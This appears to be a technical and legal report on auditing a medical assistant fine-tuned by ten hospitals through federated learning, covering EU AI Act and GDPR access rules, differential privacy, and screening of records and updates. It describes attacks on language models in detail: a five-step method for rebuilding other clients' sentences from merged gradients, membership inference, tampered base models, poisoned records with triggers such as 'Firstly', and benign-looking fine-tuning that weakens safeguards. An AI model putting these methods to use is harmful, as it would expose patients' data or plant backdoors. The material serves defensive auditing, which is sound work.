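Finally, an audit of one model provides no evidence about a model that replaces it. Balan and colleagues point out that people who use a model only through an online service can't tell which version they are using, and that the operator may substitute one that is cheaper to run. The contractor would have an incentive to do this as soon as the hospitals began paying a fixed fee.

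Matching digests can link the claims, but the link between raw data and training examples is weak. Balan and colleagues found that current methods can't fully verify the stage that turns one into the other, and that nobody had yet built a completely verifiable pipeline. In the hospital case, this is the stage at which staff select notes, remove names and shorten long letters. A hospital could start from a genuine archive and commit honestly to its final dataset, yet insert poisoned text during this stage.

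Doubts about the separate claims also add up. If each of four claims has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%. A single overall grade hides this, so the auditor should give a separate finding for each claim.

### Who counts as a provider, and from when

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) places most of its duties on the provider. This is roughly the organisation that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and releases it or puts it into service under its own name. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and for the systems that people build with them. The joint company therefore has to determine whether it provides a model, a system or both.

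Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a fine-tuner becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the fine-tuner can't find out or estimate how much computation that was, the threshold for a model without systemic risk is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²².

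The hospitals will be far below this. If a record averages 1,000 tokens, ten passes over 100,000 records come to a billion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token, which gives

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations

or about one seven-hundredth of the threshold. The company that made the base model remains its provider.

The joint company is still the provider of the assistant as an AI system, and its heaviest duties depend on whether that system is high-risk. Under Article 6(1), reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU product laws, including those on medical devices, or a safety component of one, and that product requires third-party assessment. An assistant that only tidied up the wording of letters might not be a medical device, but one that suggests doses probably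 is. The hospitals need a firm answer from a device lawyer, but the rest of this analysis assumes that the assistant is high-risk.

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as some biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to products under the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, replaced the earlier dates of August 2026 and August 2027 that the European Commission (2025) gave.

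If the hospitals put the assistant into service before August 2028, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, and this deadline may apply to public hospitals. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether another round of federated training is a significant design change. A cautious company would assume that it can be, because training on new records can change the model's behaviour even when the program stays the same.

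The requirements may also change. The Omnibus requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where product law already gives equivalent protection, so that it can limit the matching duties in the AI Act, including the rules on training data.

### What the Act requires of the data

Article 10 requires the provider of a high-risk system to develop it on datasets that meet quality criteria. According to the law firm CMS, the provider must use data management practices that suit the system's purpose, document where the data came from and how they were prepared, and look for harmful biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

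None of these criteria requires one person to read every record. Recital 69 of the Act includes among its privacy measures technology that brings algorithms to the data, so that training can proceed without copying the data between parties. But the recital does not waive the data requirements, so the joint company is still responsible for 100,000 records that none of its staff has seen.

The company can meet some criteria with totals. Each hospital can count its patients by age, sex and diagnosis, and the company can add up the counts to see whether any group is missing. Errors are harder to find, because someone has to compare letters with notes, and only the hospital's own staff may be allowed to do that. A deliberately planted record may pass both checks. Article 15 of the Act, on accuracy and cybersecurity, covers this kind of poisoning and calls for measures against manipulation of training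 data where appropriate.

The Omnibus also rewrote the rule on checking for bias with especially sensitive data, which include health records. Its new Article 4a permits this only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The provider must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or their retention period has ended. No other party may receive or access the data, so the joint company can't rely on Article 4a to send records to its private auditor for a bias test. It isn't clear whether the company itself would be one of the "other parties" in relation to a hospital. Either way, the safest course is for each hospital to run the auditor's test on its own computers and return only the result.

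### Who may demand to see the data

Two kinds of official body can ask for the training data. Notified bodies assess products before they reach the market, and market surveillance authorities, which are national regulators, police them afterwards. For the assistant, the market surveillance authority would normally be the medical device regulator.

According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, the notified body gets "full access" to the training, validation and testing datasets where relevant and within the limits of what its task requires. It may demand more evidence or tests from the provider, and if it is dissatisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out its own. It can see the trained model and its parameters only after every other reasonable way of checking has failed. The Omnibus applies all these powers to products such as medical devices, as part of the assessment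 those products already undergo.

According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, market surveillance authorities have the same full access to datasets. They may see the source code only if they need it to assess conformity and if tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents were not enough. The Omnibus didn't postpone Article 74, but an authority can hardly use this power before the rules that define high-risk systems apply.

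The legal order of access is awkward for a federated model because the records, which are hardest for the hospitals to hand over, come near the beginning, and the weights, which are easiest, come last. The joint company should volunteer the adapter on the first day, but it will still have a duty to provide access to the data.

Under Annex VII, if the training data don't meet the data requirement, the provider must retrain the system before applying for a new assessment, even if the model did well in behavioural tests. In a federation, all ten hospitals might have to take part in retraining because of one hospital's records.

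These powers don't extend to the private auditor. The joint company can give its auditor only what the hospitals have agreed to in a contract. The company depends on the same contract, because the Act requires it, as the provider, to grant access to records that the hospitals hold. Article 25(4), as amended, requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies it with a model, components, services or processes. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Whether a hospital's update counts as a component or service is debatable, but the hospitals should sign such an agreement anyway. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt from this requirement, except those supplying general-purpose models.

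### Whether computed answers count as full access

The hospitals would prefer not to give officials a copy of the records. They could instead let an inspector read records over a secure connection that doesn't allow copying. Or they could offer computed access, where they run the inspector's program at each site and send back only its results.

Reading over a secure connection fits the text well. Article 74(12) and Annex VII both include access through "technical means and tools enabling remote access", where appropriate and with security safeguards. Computed access is more doubtful, and the wording supports two readings:

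- On the strict reading, "full" describes what the official may see, and remote tools are merely a way of seeing it. A program's results are then evidence about the dataset, and the official still hasn't had access to it.
- On the flexible reading, the official is entitled only to what the task requires. If a program can settle whether any record postdates 2025, reading the records would add nothing, and the duty to process no more personal data than necessary would count against it.

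In *Market surveillance and control of AI systems in the Union market*, a legal commentary on Article 74, Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025) find no explanation in the Act or its recitals of when access is relevant and necessary or when remote access is appropriate. They suggest that these qualifiers may be there to make authorities match their powers to the risk, and they conclude that the law needs more detail. They also cite critics of the original proposal who warned that the datasets might no longer exist by the time an authority asked for them, and that keeping them could conflict with data minimisation. They say the final text does not address these objections.

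The strict reading seems better for planning, at least when an official has a specific reason to look. A program finds only what someone thought to search for. If an outside service had put the same odd phrase in 300 letters, a person might notice after reading twenty, but a program that checked dates and duplicates would miss it. The flexible reading makes sense as a first step, since computed answers may satisfy an official who has no particular suspicion.

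The hospitals' agreement should therefore require each hospital to run approved programs on request and to let an authorised official read records on its premises or over a secure connection. Each hospital should also keep the exact dataset behind its published digest for a fixed period, because an inspector can't use the digest without it, and document the legal basis for keeping it.

### What the rules on general-purpose models add

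Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The auditor can use the base model's summary to learn what kinds of text the model had seen before the hospitals began fine-tuning it. The joint company doesn't have to publish a summary because it isn't the provider of a general-purpose model. If it were, its summary would cover only the data it had added, and an auditor couldn't tell from an entry such as "discharge letters from ten hospitals" that 250 of the letters were poisoned.

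Article 92, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model when it has too little information to judge whether the provider complies, or when it is investigating a systemic risk. It may then request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported that draft procedural rules would extend this access to model weights and hosting infrastructure. These provisions do not let the Commission read training data, and they would not cover the hospitals' adapter in any case.

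| Provision | Who must do or may see what | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | The provider must train a high-risk system on data that meet the quality criteria | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for medical devices |
| Annex VII, points 4.3 to 4.5 | A notified body may see the datasets, run its own tests and, as a last resort, see the trained model | In practice, the same dates |
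| Article 74(12) | A market surveillance authority may see the documents and datasets | In practice, the same dates |
| Article 53 | Anyone may read a summary of a general-purpose model's training content | 2 August 2025, with a transition for older models |
| Article 92 | The Commission may examine a general-purpose model | 2 August 2026 |

### Data-protection duties that continue alongside

The AI Act leaves the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in force, with narrow exceptions such as the bias rule in Article 4a. Each hospital still needs a lawful basis for training on its patients' records, and another for showing those records to anyone. If an authority demands access under Article 74, the hospital can cite a legal duty as its basis, but it has no such duty when the joint company's private auditor asks.

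Federated learning helps with these obligations but does not remove them. *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises the EU's own institutions, describes the method as promising because keeping raw data where they are mitigates privacy risks. But the model is still shared, and since it can reproduce training text, the auditor might receive personal data inside the adapter without opening a patient's file.

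The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood both that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set and that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. Authorities judge this case by case and must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

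If the hospitals can't show this, they should treat the adapter as health data. Giving it to the auditor is then a disclosure that needs its own legal basis, a confidentiality agreement, and a secure place to run the tests. Differential privacy would strengthen the case for anonymity, but a stated ε that the auditor can't confirm wouldn't be enough to establish it.

Under the same opinion, unlawful training may affect whether a model can lawfully be used later, unless the model is truly anonymous. An organisation that deploys a model developed by another is expected to make an appropriate assessment of how it was developed. The joint company therefore has a reason to ask about more than the content of the records. The data claim should include a statement from each hospital of its legal basis for using the records, which its data protection officer can sign without showing the auditor any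 of them.

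## Choosing the privacy protection and what it leaves visible to an auditor

An auditor could check the hospitals' data claim most directly by working backwards from the model to the records that shaped it. Privacy attackers do the same thing, so any protection that defeats them also deprives the auditor of a method. Differential privacy limits the auditor less than one might expect, because it hides the influence of a single record on the model but can leave the combined influence of hundreds of records visible.

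### What updates leak

A model update can reveal text from a hospital's records even though the records stay in the hospital. A language model's input table has one row of numbers per token, and in many models a training text changes only the rows of the tokens it contains. In those models, anyone who sees the update can list the words in the text. Suliman and Leith (2022) recovered typed words, and their order, from the training of the next-word model in Google's Gboard keyboard. *DAGER* (2024) presented the first method for recovering whole batches of text exactly.

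Those attacks start from one client's update, so secure aggregation looked like an answer to them. But Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, showed that an ordinary participant can rebuild other clients' sentences from the merged update alone. The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker compares two successive versions of the shared model to get the merged gradient G, then removes its own contribution. With c clients, the average gradient of the others is (cG − G_own) / (c − 1).
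2. It lists the tokens whose rows in the input table changed.
3. It builds candidate sentences from those tokens, one token at a time, and keeps the ones that read fluently and fit the gradient.
4. It computes the gradient each candidate would have produced, and accepts a candidate only if that gradient is present in the merged one at a consistent strength.
5. It subtracts the gradients of the accepted sentences and starts again on what is left.

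Repeating the subtraction nearly doubled the number of sentences recovered in a test with 128 short sentences from film reviews, from 51 after the first pass to 100 after eight. The best result was 80.2% of sentences, from merged updates with up to four times as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension (the length of the list of numbers it keeps for each token). Earlier attacks recovered no sentence exactly under those conditions. The abstract reports 100% precision, meaning that every accepted sentence was real, but precision was lower on longer texts, falling to 66.7% on emails of up to 96 tokens.

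The ten hospitals are much harder targets. Between merges, the other nine would train on about 90 million tokens, which is over 20,000 times a hidden dimension of 4,096. Shrikanth and colleagues found that recovery falls towards zero as this ratio grows. They attacked full fine-tuning of models with a particular internal layout, but typical LoRA fine-tuning leaves the input table frozen, so the attack would have no rows to read.

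Adapters can still leak in other ways. *MineGrad* (2026) reconstructed tokens from the LoRA updates of single users training small text classifiers, even at rank 4. A hospital that sends an update after every small batch would therefore take a greater risk than one that sends an update after a full pass over its data. *TIGER* (2026) distinguishes a curious coordinator, who follows the protocol and studies the updates, from a malicious one, who alters the model sent to clients so that their updates leak more. Clients may catch a malicious coordinator if they can inspect the model they receive, so the hospitals should at least compare digests of their copies.

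An auditor who asks for unprotected updates may therefore be asking for patient data. Shrikanth and colleagues tried two defences in the film-review test. Clipping alone changed nothing, but random noise stopped exact recovery at every level they tried. Suliman and Leith, though, found local noise ineffective against their attack. The hospitals shouldn't rely on noise unless they have calculated it to meet a stated ε.

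### What the finished model leaks

The merged model can also reproduce its training text when prompted to write. In *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), four clients fine-tuned Llama models on Enron emails for 60 rounds, using each email only once. In one attack, the researchers gave the model the first 80% of an email and compared its continuation with the real ending. In the last ten rounds, the models with 1, 8 and 13 billion parameters reproduced 1.0%, 1.5% and 2.0% of the endings almost perfectly.

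These shares are small, but they would be alarming for medical records. Guo and colleagues also searched by hand for names, dates, phone numbers, email addresses and web links in the best 30% of the reconstructions from the 8-billion-parameter model, and found that 44 of 118 were correct. This rate overstates the risk for an average email, because these were the best reconstructions and the attacker already had most of each text.

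A second attack gave the model no text. Some of the model's output closely matched training emails, with similarity scores that approached 100%. The highest scores are averages over the best three of 30 samples in each round, so they show that such leaks happen but give little idea of how often.

Any hospital could make the leak worse by comparing successive versions of the shared model. A token whose probability has just jumped probably appeared in recent training data, and Guo and colleagues used these jumps to improve their guesses. LoRA reduced leakage but didn't reliably prevent it. At rank 32, the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models leaked little, apparently because they also learned little, while leakage from the two larger models rose during training.

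An auditor may want to know whether the training data included a particular letter from 2017, which the hospitals' data claim forbids. With a copy of the letter, the auditor could test whether the model predicts it suspiciously well. Attackers call this membership inference, and differential privacy limits it by definition. If the test wrongly flags 1% of unused letters, then at ε = 1 it can correctly flag a used letter at most 2.7% of the time, plus δ. In *SoK*, Amit, Goldsteen and Farkash (2024) found that differential privacy combined with low-rank adapters gave the best protection against membership inference, so that combination would be the worst for an auditor who depended on the test.

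Without differential privacy, how much a fine-tuned model reveals about its training records can depend on who supplied the base model. In *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), an attacker tampered with a base model before others fine-tuned it. On one set of personal details, membership inference with a 1% false-alarm rate caught almost none of the targeted records without the tampering and as many as 87% with it. Differential privacy's bound holds for any base model that the supplier prepared without seeing the hospitals' records.

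### What an auditor may do with privately trained weights

Differential privacy has a property that is very convenient for audits: no later processing can weaken it. Let M be the private training procedure and f anything the auditor does with its result. For a set T of possible audit findings, let f⁻¹(T) be the set of weights that lead to one of them. Then

Pr[f(M(D)) ∈ T] = Pr[M(D) ∈ f⁻¹(T)] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ f⁻¹(T)] + δ

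The last probability is the chance of the same finding without the record in question. The auditor can therefore ask the model a million questions, compare the adapter with the original weights, or run the attacks of Guo and colleagues without changing ε. This holds even if the auditor already knows a lot about the patients from other sources. Confirming that the hospitals added the noise requires a cryptographic proof or trusted hardware.

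The guarantee covers only what was computed with noise added. If a hospital also gives the auditor exact loss figures or the results of a program run on the raw records, the guarantee does not cover them. The hospital can add noise to these results too, but the ε values add up. By the simplest rule, a patient protected at ε = 1 in the adapter and ε = 0.5 in a table of counts has a combined ε of 1.5. Before training, the hospitals should therefore agree with the auditor on which statistics they will release, and set aside part of the privacy budget for them.

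Who adds the noise also determines what the auditor can see. Suppose that hiding one patient takes noise with standard deviation s, and that the hospitals combine their updates after every training step. If each hospital adds the full amount of noise, every individual update is protected, and the coordinator can keep all of them for the auditor. The noise in the sum of ten hospitals' updates has a standard deviation of √10 · s, or about 3.2s.

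If the ten hospitals instead shared the noise, as in the scheme that NIST describes, each would add s/√10, and the sum of their updates would contain s. The model would be more accurate, but each update would have less than a third of the noise it needs on its own, so the hospitals would have to hide it with secure aggregation and could not show it to the auditor. If the three hospitals that nobody vouched for added no noise, the sum would contain only 84% of the intended amount.

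The first arrangement is better for the hospitals. They train for a full pass between merges, so each can run ordinary private training on its own records and track its own privacy budget. The auditor can examine each hospital's update, but the merged model contains about three times as much noise.

### How many poisoned records the guarantee covers

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the model, so it also gives some protection against poisoned records. Its definition implies how quickly that protection weakens as the number of poisoned records grows.

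Let p₀ be the chance that training on clean data produces a certain bad model, such as one with a particular backdoor. After one poisoned record, the chance is at most e^ε p₀ + δ. A second record multiplies that whole expression by e^ε and adds another δ. After k records, the limit is

pₖ ≤ e^(kε) p₀ + δ (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

Privacy researchers call this rule group privacy. The table gives the limit for ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and an original chance of one in a million.

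| Poisoned records | Multiplier of the original chance | Multiplier of δ | Highest possible chance of the bad model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1 | 0.0013% |
| 5 | 148 | 86 | 0.10% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 12,818 | 15% |
| 12 | 162,755 | 94,719 | No limit, since the formula exceeds 100% |

The bound is already useless at twelve records, and the auditor should plan for a few hundred. To keep the multiplier at 2.7 for 250 poisoned records, the hospitals would need ε = 0.004, which requires roughly 250 times as much noise as ε = 1. With that much noise, the assistant would probably learn almost nothing.

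The limit exists because private training treats records that teach a backdoor the same way as records that teach a useful skill. Clipping caps each record's contribution to the gradient at C. If 50 records in a batch push in the same direction, their combined contribution can reach 50C, while the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of only σC, where σ is usually around 1. The model learns to write discharge letters because thousands of records push in the same direction, and it can learn a trigger in the same way. This helps the auditor, because a behaviour strong enough to survive the noise is present in the model, where tests may find it.

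Private training may stop an attack even when its theoretical bound guarantees nothing, but experiments have given mixed results. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes work in which private training defended against poisoning. The poisoned examples had unusually large gradients that pointed in unusual directions, so clipping and noise reduced their influence. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) describes the theoretical bound as loose, so protection could be better in practice, but it also reports that earlier tests against backdoors were not promising. Clipping may also do little late in training, since Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned examples produce almost no gradient once the model has learned the trigger. The auditor should not assume that the hospitals' model resists backdoors based on ε alone.

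### Protecting a whole hospital

Client-level protection would solve the problem in principle, because it would limit what any single hospital could plant in the model, however many records it poisoned. The amount of noise required makes this difficult in practice.

Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets*, give the standard formula. With S for the clipping limit and m for the number of clients in a round, the noise in each parameter of the averaged update has standard deviation zS/m. The noise scale z is 1 for what engineers call unit noise. Across p trained parameters, the noise has a total length of about

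(zS / m) · √p

With 10 million trained parameters, √p is about 3,162. If ten hospitals trained at unit noise, the noise vector in their averaged update would be about 316 times as long as the clipping limit, while the average without noise can't be longer than the limit. With 100,000 phones in a round, the noise would be about 0.03 times the limit.

Comparing lengths exaggerates the damage somewhat, since much of the noise falls in directions that hardly affect the model's answers. Useful changes also add up over several rounds while random noise partly cancels, so after ten rounds the ratio would be about 100 instead of 316, which is still far too high. Because every hospital takes part in every round, this noise would also give only a weak privacy guarantee, a client-level ε of about 18 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The hospitals could shrink the noise by training fewer parameters, but they could train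 only 100 if they wanted to bring it down to the clipping limit.

Augenstein and colleagues ran into the same problem. In a simulation with 10 users per round, their image generator worked only with z = 0.01, which gave an ε of about 10 million, too high to guarantee any meaningful privacy. They calculated that sampling 1,000 users per round from 250,000 eligible users would allow z = 1 and an ε of 2.38.

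The hospitals' remaining option is to protect individual patients. With batches of 1,000 records and unit noise, the noise from one hospital would be about 3 times the clipping limit at each step. Averaging over ten hospitals would reduce it to about the limit. The stated ε has to cover all ten passes over the data and all the letters belonging to any one patient.

### The cost in accuracy

Early results for private fine-tuning were encouraging. In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2022, first posted in 2021), Yu, Naik and colleagues trained under 1% of the parameters of RoBERTa-Large, a model for understanding text. The model averaged 90.3% accuracy on four tasks at ε = 6.7, compared with 93.4% for ordinary full fine-tuning. The loss was larger for writing. GPT-2 XL's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human-written text, fell from 48.1 to 43.8 at ε = 6.8 on a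 task that required turning structured facts into sentences.

NIST warns that larger models need more noise, yet Yu and colleagues found that larger models lost less accuracy. On one task, privacy protection lowered accuracy by 4.1 percentage points for the smaller RoBERTa and 2.4 for the larger one. Both can be true because the total noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters being trained, and an adapter keeps that number small however large the base model is. The hospitals should therefore use a small adapter on a capable base model.

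However, these scores come from weak guarantees. At ε = 6.7, the guarantee still allows one record to make an outcome more than 800 times as likely. Stricter budgets can hurt model quality, as Chua and colleagues found with emails at ε = 1. Guo and colleagues found the same tradeoff in 2025 experiments on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Private training greatly reduced leakage but made the models fit their data less well. Cutting the noise to a twentieth improved the fit but increased leakage.

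None of these studies measured drug doses. A loss of three percentage points may be tolerable in a classifier, but the hospitals' behaviour claim allows fewer than one dangerous dose in 1,000 letters. The auditor therefore has to run the dose test on the privately trained adapter, not on a version trained without noise, such as one the contractor may have built during development.

### The uncertain effect on refusals

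No one seems to have published refusal rates measured before and after differentially private fine-tuning on ordinary data. The closest evidence concerns alignment, the training that makes a model follow human preferences. In *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran this training privately on an 8-billion-parameter Llama and scored its answers with a separate reward model. With their best method, the score was 1.49 at ε = 1, 1.70 at ε = 2 and 1.88 at ε = 3, compared with 1.87 without privacy.

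There is only thin evidence that alignment training works as well at ε = 3 as without any privacy. Each score is an average over 300 prompts, reported without a margin of error. The score at ε = 0, where a model can learn nothing from the data, was 1.60, higher than at ε = 1. Chen and colleagues suggest that noise overwhelms the weak signal at such a strict setting. The prompts covered facts, reasoning, summaries and creative writing, so a high score is weak evidence of how the model handles harmful requests. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared harmfulness with refusals, they found that even safety measures can disagree.

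Clipping limits how far any one record can pull the hospitals' assistant away from its safety training. But Yu and colleagues point out that noise can make a model lose what it learned earlier, especially when training changes all the weights. An adapter confines the noise to fewer directions, though nobody knows whether refusals depend on those directions.

The contractor could test this before the hospitals train on any patient data by fine-tuning the base model twice on public or invented letters, once with the planned noise and once without. The auditor could then send both versions the same harmful requests. If only the noisy version refuses less, the hospitals will know that the privacy setting, not their records, is the cause.

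### Reading synthetic records instead of real ones

An auditor who isn't allowed to read the private data can instead read synthetic examples that resemble it. In Augenstein and colleagues' method, the clients train a model to generate these examples under differential privacy. Generating text from the trained model is post-processing, so people can read as many examples as they like without raising ε.

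They tested the idea on two bugs they had introduced. The first was in a simulated keyboard app. A faulty program joined the first two words of 10% of sentences in a collection of Stack Overflow posts, so that "Good day" became one unknown word. An engineer would notice a jump in unknown words but couldn't look at them. The team trained one model on the sentences and another only on the unknown words, with and without the bug. Without the bug, the most likely unknown words were programming terms such as "regex". With the bug, the list began with "i have" and "i am", and the spaces inside these entries showed that words were being joined. The data came from 342,477 users, and the privacy budget was ε = 9.22.

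The second bug inverted the colours of handwritten characters on half of the simulated phones. The team trained one image generator on data from users for whom a character-recognition program worked well, and another on data from those for whom it worked badly. The generated characters were rough, but one set was plainly the negative of the other.

Augenstein and colleagues used generators that are small by today's standards. Chen and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which researchers privately fine-tuned pretrained language models to write synthetic text, which should produce far more convincing letters. Those researchers wanted useful text that didn't expose people, and finding poisoned records is a harder test. A separate generator would need its own share of the privacy budget, but the hospitals can avoid this because the auditor can have the privately trained assistant write letters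 from invented notes or from nothing.

Synthetic letters are good for finding faults that affect a large part of the data, such as missing units, badly removed names or one hospital's odd template, but bad at revealing rare examples. For the rarest examples, this limitation follows from the privacy guarantee. Suppose one letter contains a harmful instruction so peculiar that a generator trained without it would never write it. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the chance that the instruction appears in any of the auditor's samples is at most 1 in 100,000, however many the auditor reads. If five patients' letters contain it, the limit rises to 86 in 100,000.

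With 250 poisoned letters, the guarantee no longer prevents an auditor from discovering them, but they would make up just 0.25% of the data. Even if the generator reproduced them at their true rate, the auditor would have to read about 1,200 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. The keyboard bug affected a share 40 times as large. Augenstein and colleagues say that generators still need to get better at revealing bugs present in only a small amount of data.

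The auditor can improve the odds by having the hospitals train a generator only on suspicious records, such as letters that the base model finds unusually hard to predict. If 1,000 letters qualified and all 250 poisoned ones were among them, a quarter of the generator's training data would be poisoned. But a smaller dataset needs more noise relative to its signal, and a dishonest hospital could withhold its poisoned records. The auditor would at least need to know that the generator and the assistant were trained on the same committed records.

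An auditor would miss some harmful examples even when reading a perfect copy of the training data. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) took harmless instructions, reworded them so that a safety-trained model was more likely to refuse, and paired them with their original helpful answers. Fine-tuning on these pairs substantially weakened the safeguards of three models, although no pair contained anything harmful. A trigger such as "Firstly" would also look harmless in a discharge letter.

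Wrong doses raise the opposite problem, because a generator can add errors of its own. If a synthetic letter gives ten times the normal dose, the auditor can't tell from the letter whether the dose came from a real record or the generator invented it. But the auditor can ask each hospital to search its own archive for doses above a stated limit.

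## Screening data and updates before they enter the model

The hospitals can try to stop a poisoned record before it changes their assistant by screening either the record itself or the update that a hospital computes from it. Screening records makes it possible to examine the text, but the check runs on a computer that belongs to the hospital under suspicion. The coordinator can screen updates instead, but these are only numbers, and secure aggregation hides even those.

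### Screening by whoever holds the records

Companies that fine-tune models for paying customers can read all the training data they screen. On Azure, according to Microsoft's documentation as of March 2025, a program checks the data while the customer is importing it. If it finds harmful content above a set severity level, the training job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories, such as violence or self-harm. Microsoft also tests the finished model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI runs safety checks on every fine-tuned model too, according to its *Safety checks* page. But it is closing its fine-tuning service, and as of June 2026 its *Supervised fine-tuning* page lists the service as closed to new users. Customers who move to open-weight models will have to do their own screening.

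A filter that reads one example at a time will miss datasets that are harmful only when their examples are read together. In *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) therefore gave an AI agent the whole dataset and the model before and after training, and asked it for a risk score. They tested it on eight strong attacks. The hospitals' auditor could give such an agent both versions of the model, but not the dataset.

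Each hospital can still run a screening program, written by the contractor, on its own records. The program could look for letters outside the agreed dates, near-duplicates, doses above a stated limit and openly harmful text. The harm filter would need adjusting for medicine, because a general-purpose filter may flag a letter about an overdose or an assault as self-harm or violence. Deleting all such letters would leave the assistant poorly trained for those patients. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of the records, each hospital's staff would have 100 letters to read, which is a manageable number.

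The hospital then reports that its records passed, and the auditor has to decide how much to trust that report. On a hosted service, the company that checks the file also trains on it, so the customer can't swap the file in between. But a dishonest hospital can screen one folder and train on another, alter the screening program, or invent the result. It can also test its poisoned letters against the filter in private and reword them until they pass. Azure customers can retry too, and Microsoft doesn't charge for jobs that fail because of harmful training data, but it can see the failed attempts.

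Comparing digests would expose a swapped folder, but the hospital runs both the screening and the training program, so the comparison is only as trustworthy as the hospital's computers. A surprise visit would be a stronger check. After all ten hospitals published their digests, the auditor would pick a few hospitals and have someone from another hospital rerun the screening on each stored dataset with a clean copy of the program. A hospital couldn't clean up its records before the visit without changing the digest.

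The auditor should also keep the filter version fixed. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complained that a dataset that had once produced a passing model now produced a failing one with the same settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again. Stating in an audit report that data passed screening means little unless the reader can find out which program screened it and with what thresholds.

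Even a good filter whose results are reported honestly can miss obedience examples like those of Qi and colleagues, or a trigger such as "Firstly". This is the main reason to examine updates as well.

### Comparing updates with one another

The coordinator can compare the updates and reduce the influence of any that look odd. Merging rules that do this are called robust aggregation, and *ByzSFL* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common ones. In the earlier single-parameter example, seven hospitals move the parameter up by 0.02 and three move it down by 0.03, so the ordinary mean is an increase of 0.005.

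- The median rule sorts the ten values of each parameter and takes the middle. Here it gives 0.02.
- The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. If it drops three at each end, it also gives 0.02.
- Krum looks at whole updates instead of single parameters. With n clients, of which f may be malicious, it scores each update by adding up its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and keeps the update with the lowest score.

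With n = 10 and f = 3, Krum scores each update using its five nearest neighbours. An honest hospital has at least five neighbours at distance zero, so its score is 0. Even if the three malicious hospitals send identical updates, each has only two neighbours at distance zero. Its other three must be honest hospitals at a distance of 0.05, which gives it a score of 3 × 0.05² = 0.0075. Krum keeps the update with the lowest score, so it keeps an honest one.

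In practice, honest hospitals' updates also differ from one another, because the hospitals treat different patients and write letters in different styles. A children's hospital might look like an outlier because it is the only one in the group. A hospital that runs the agreed program on harmful examples produces an update of ordinary size, which may be no further from the others than an honest hospital's update. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2025) found that rules of this kind can miss such malicious updates. Zhao and colleagues had better results with Krum, but they tested it against a backdoor in clients that were themselves honest.

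### A probe for adapter updates

If harmful training leaves a recognisable mark on an adapter, the coordinator could look for the mark instead of for outliers. Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, trained a small classifier, called a probe, to do this. It works as follows:

1. Before the real training begins, the organisers simulate clients that fine-tune on ordinary data and clients that fine-tune on harmful data. They save the resulting adapters and label each one.
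2. From each adapter they take only the B matrices in the model's first layer, subtract the starting values, and string the differences into one long list x. They divide x by its length, which leaves its direction, x̃.
3. They fit a logistic regression, which learns a list of weights a and a constant c. The score s = σ(a · x̃ + c) lies between 0 and 1, where σ is the function that squeezes any number into that range. A score of 0.8 or more counts as malicious.
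4. During the real training, the probe scores each client's update, and the coordinator turns the scores into a trust weight v between 0 and 1.

The coordinator then merges the updates with a modified version of the usual formula:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖvₖ / Σⱼ nⱼvⱼ) Δₖ

If the seven known hospitals each get a trust weight of 0.95 and the three others each get 0.05, the three have 2.2% of the total influence instead of 30%. The coordinator skips any round in which the average trust weight falls below 0.2, because the division would otherwise scale tiny weights back up to full size.

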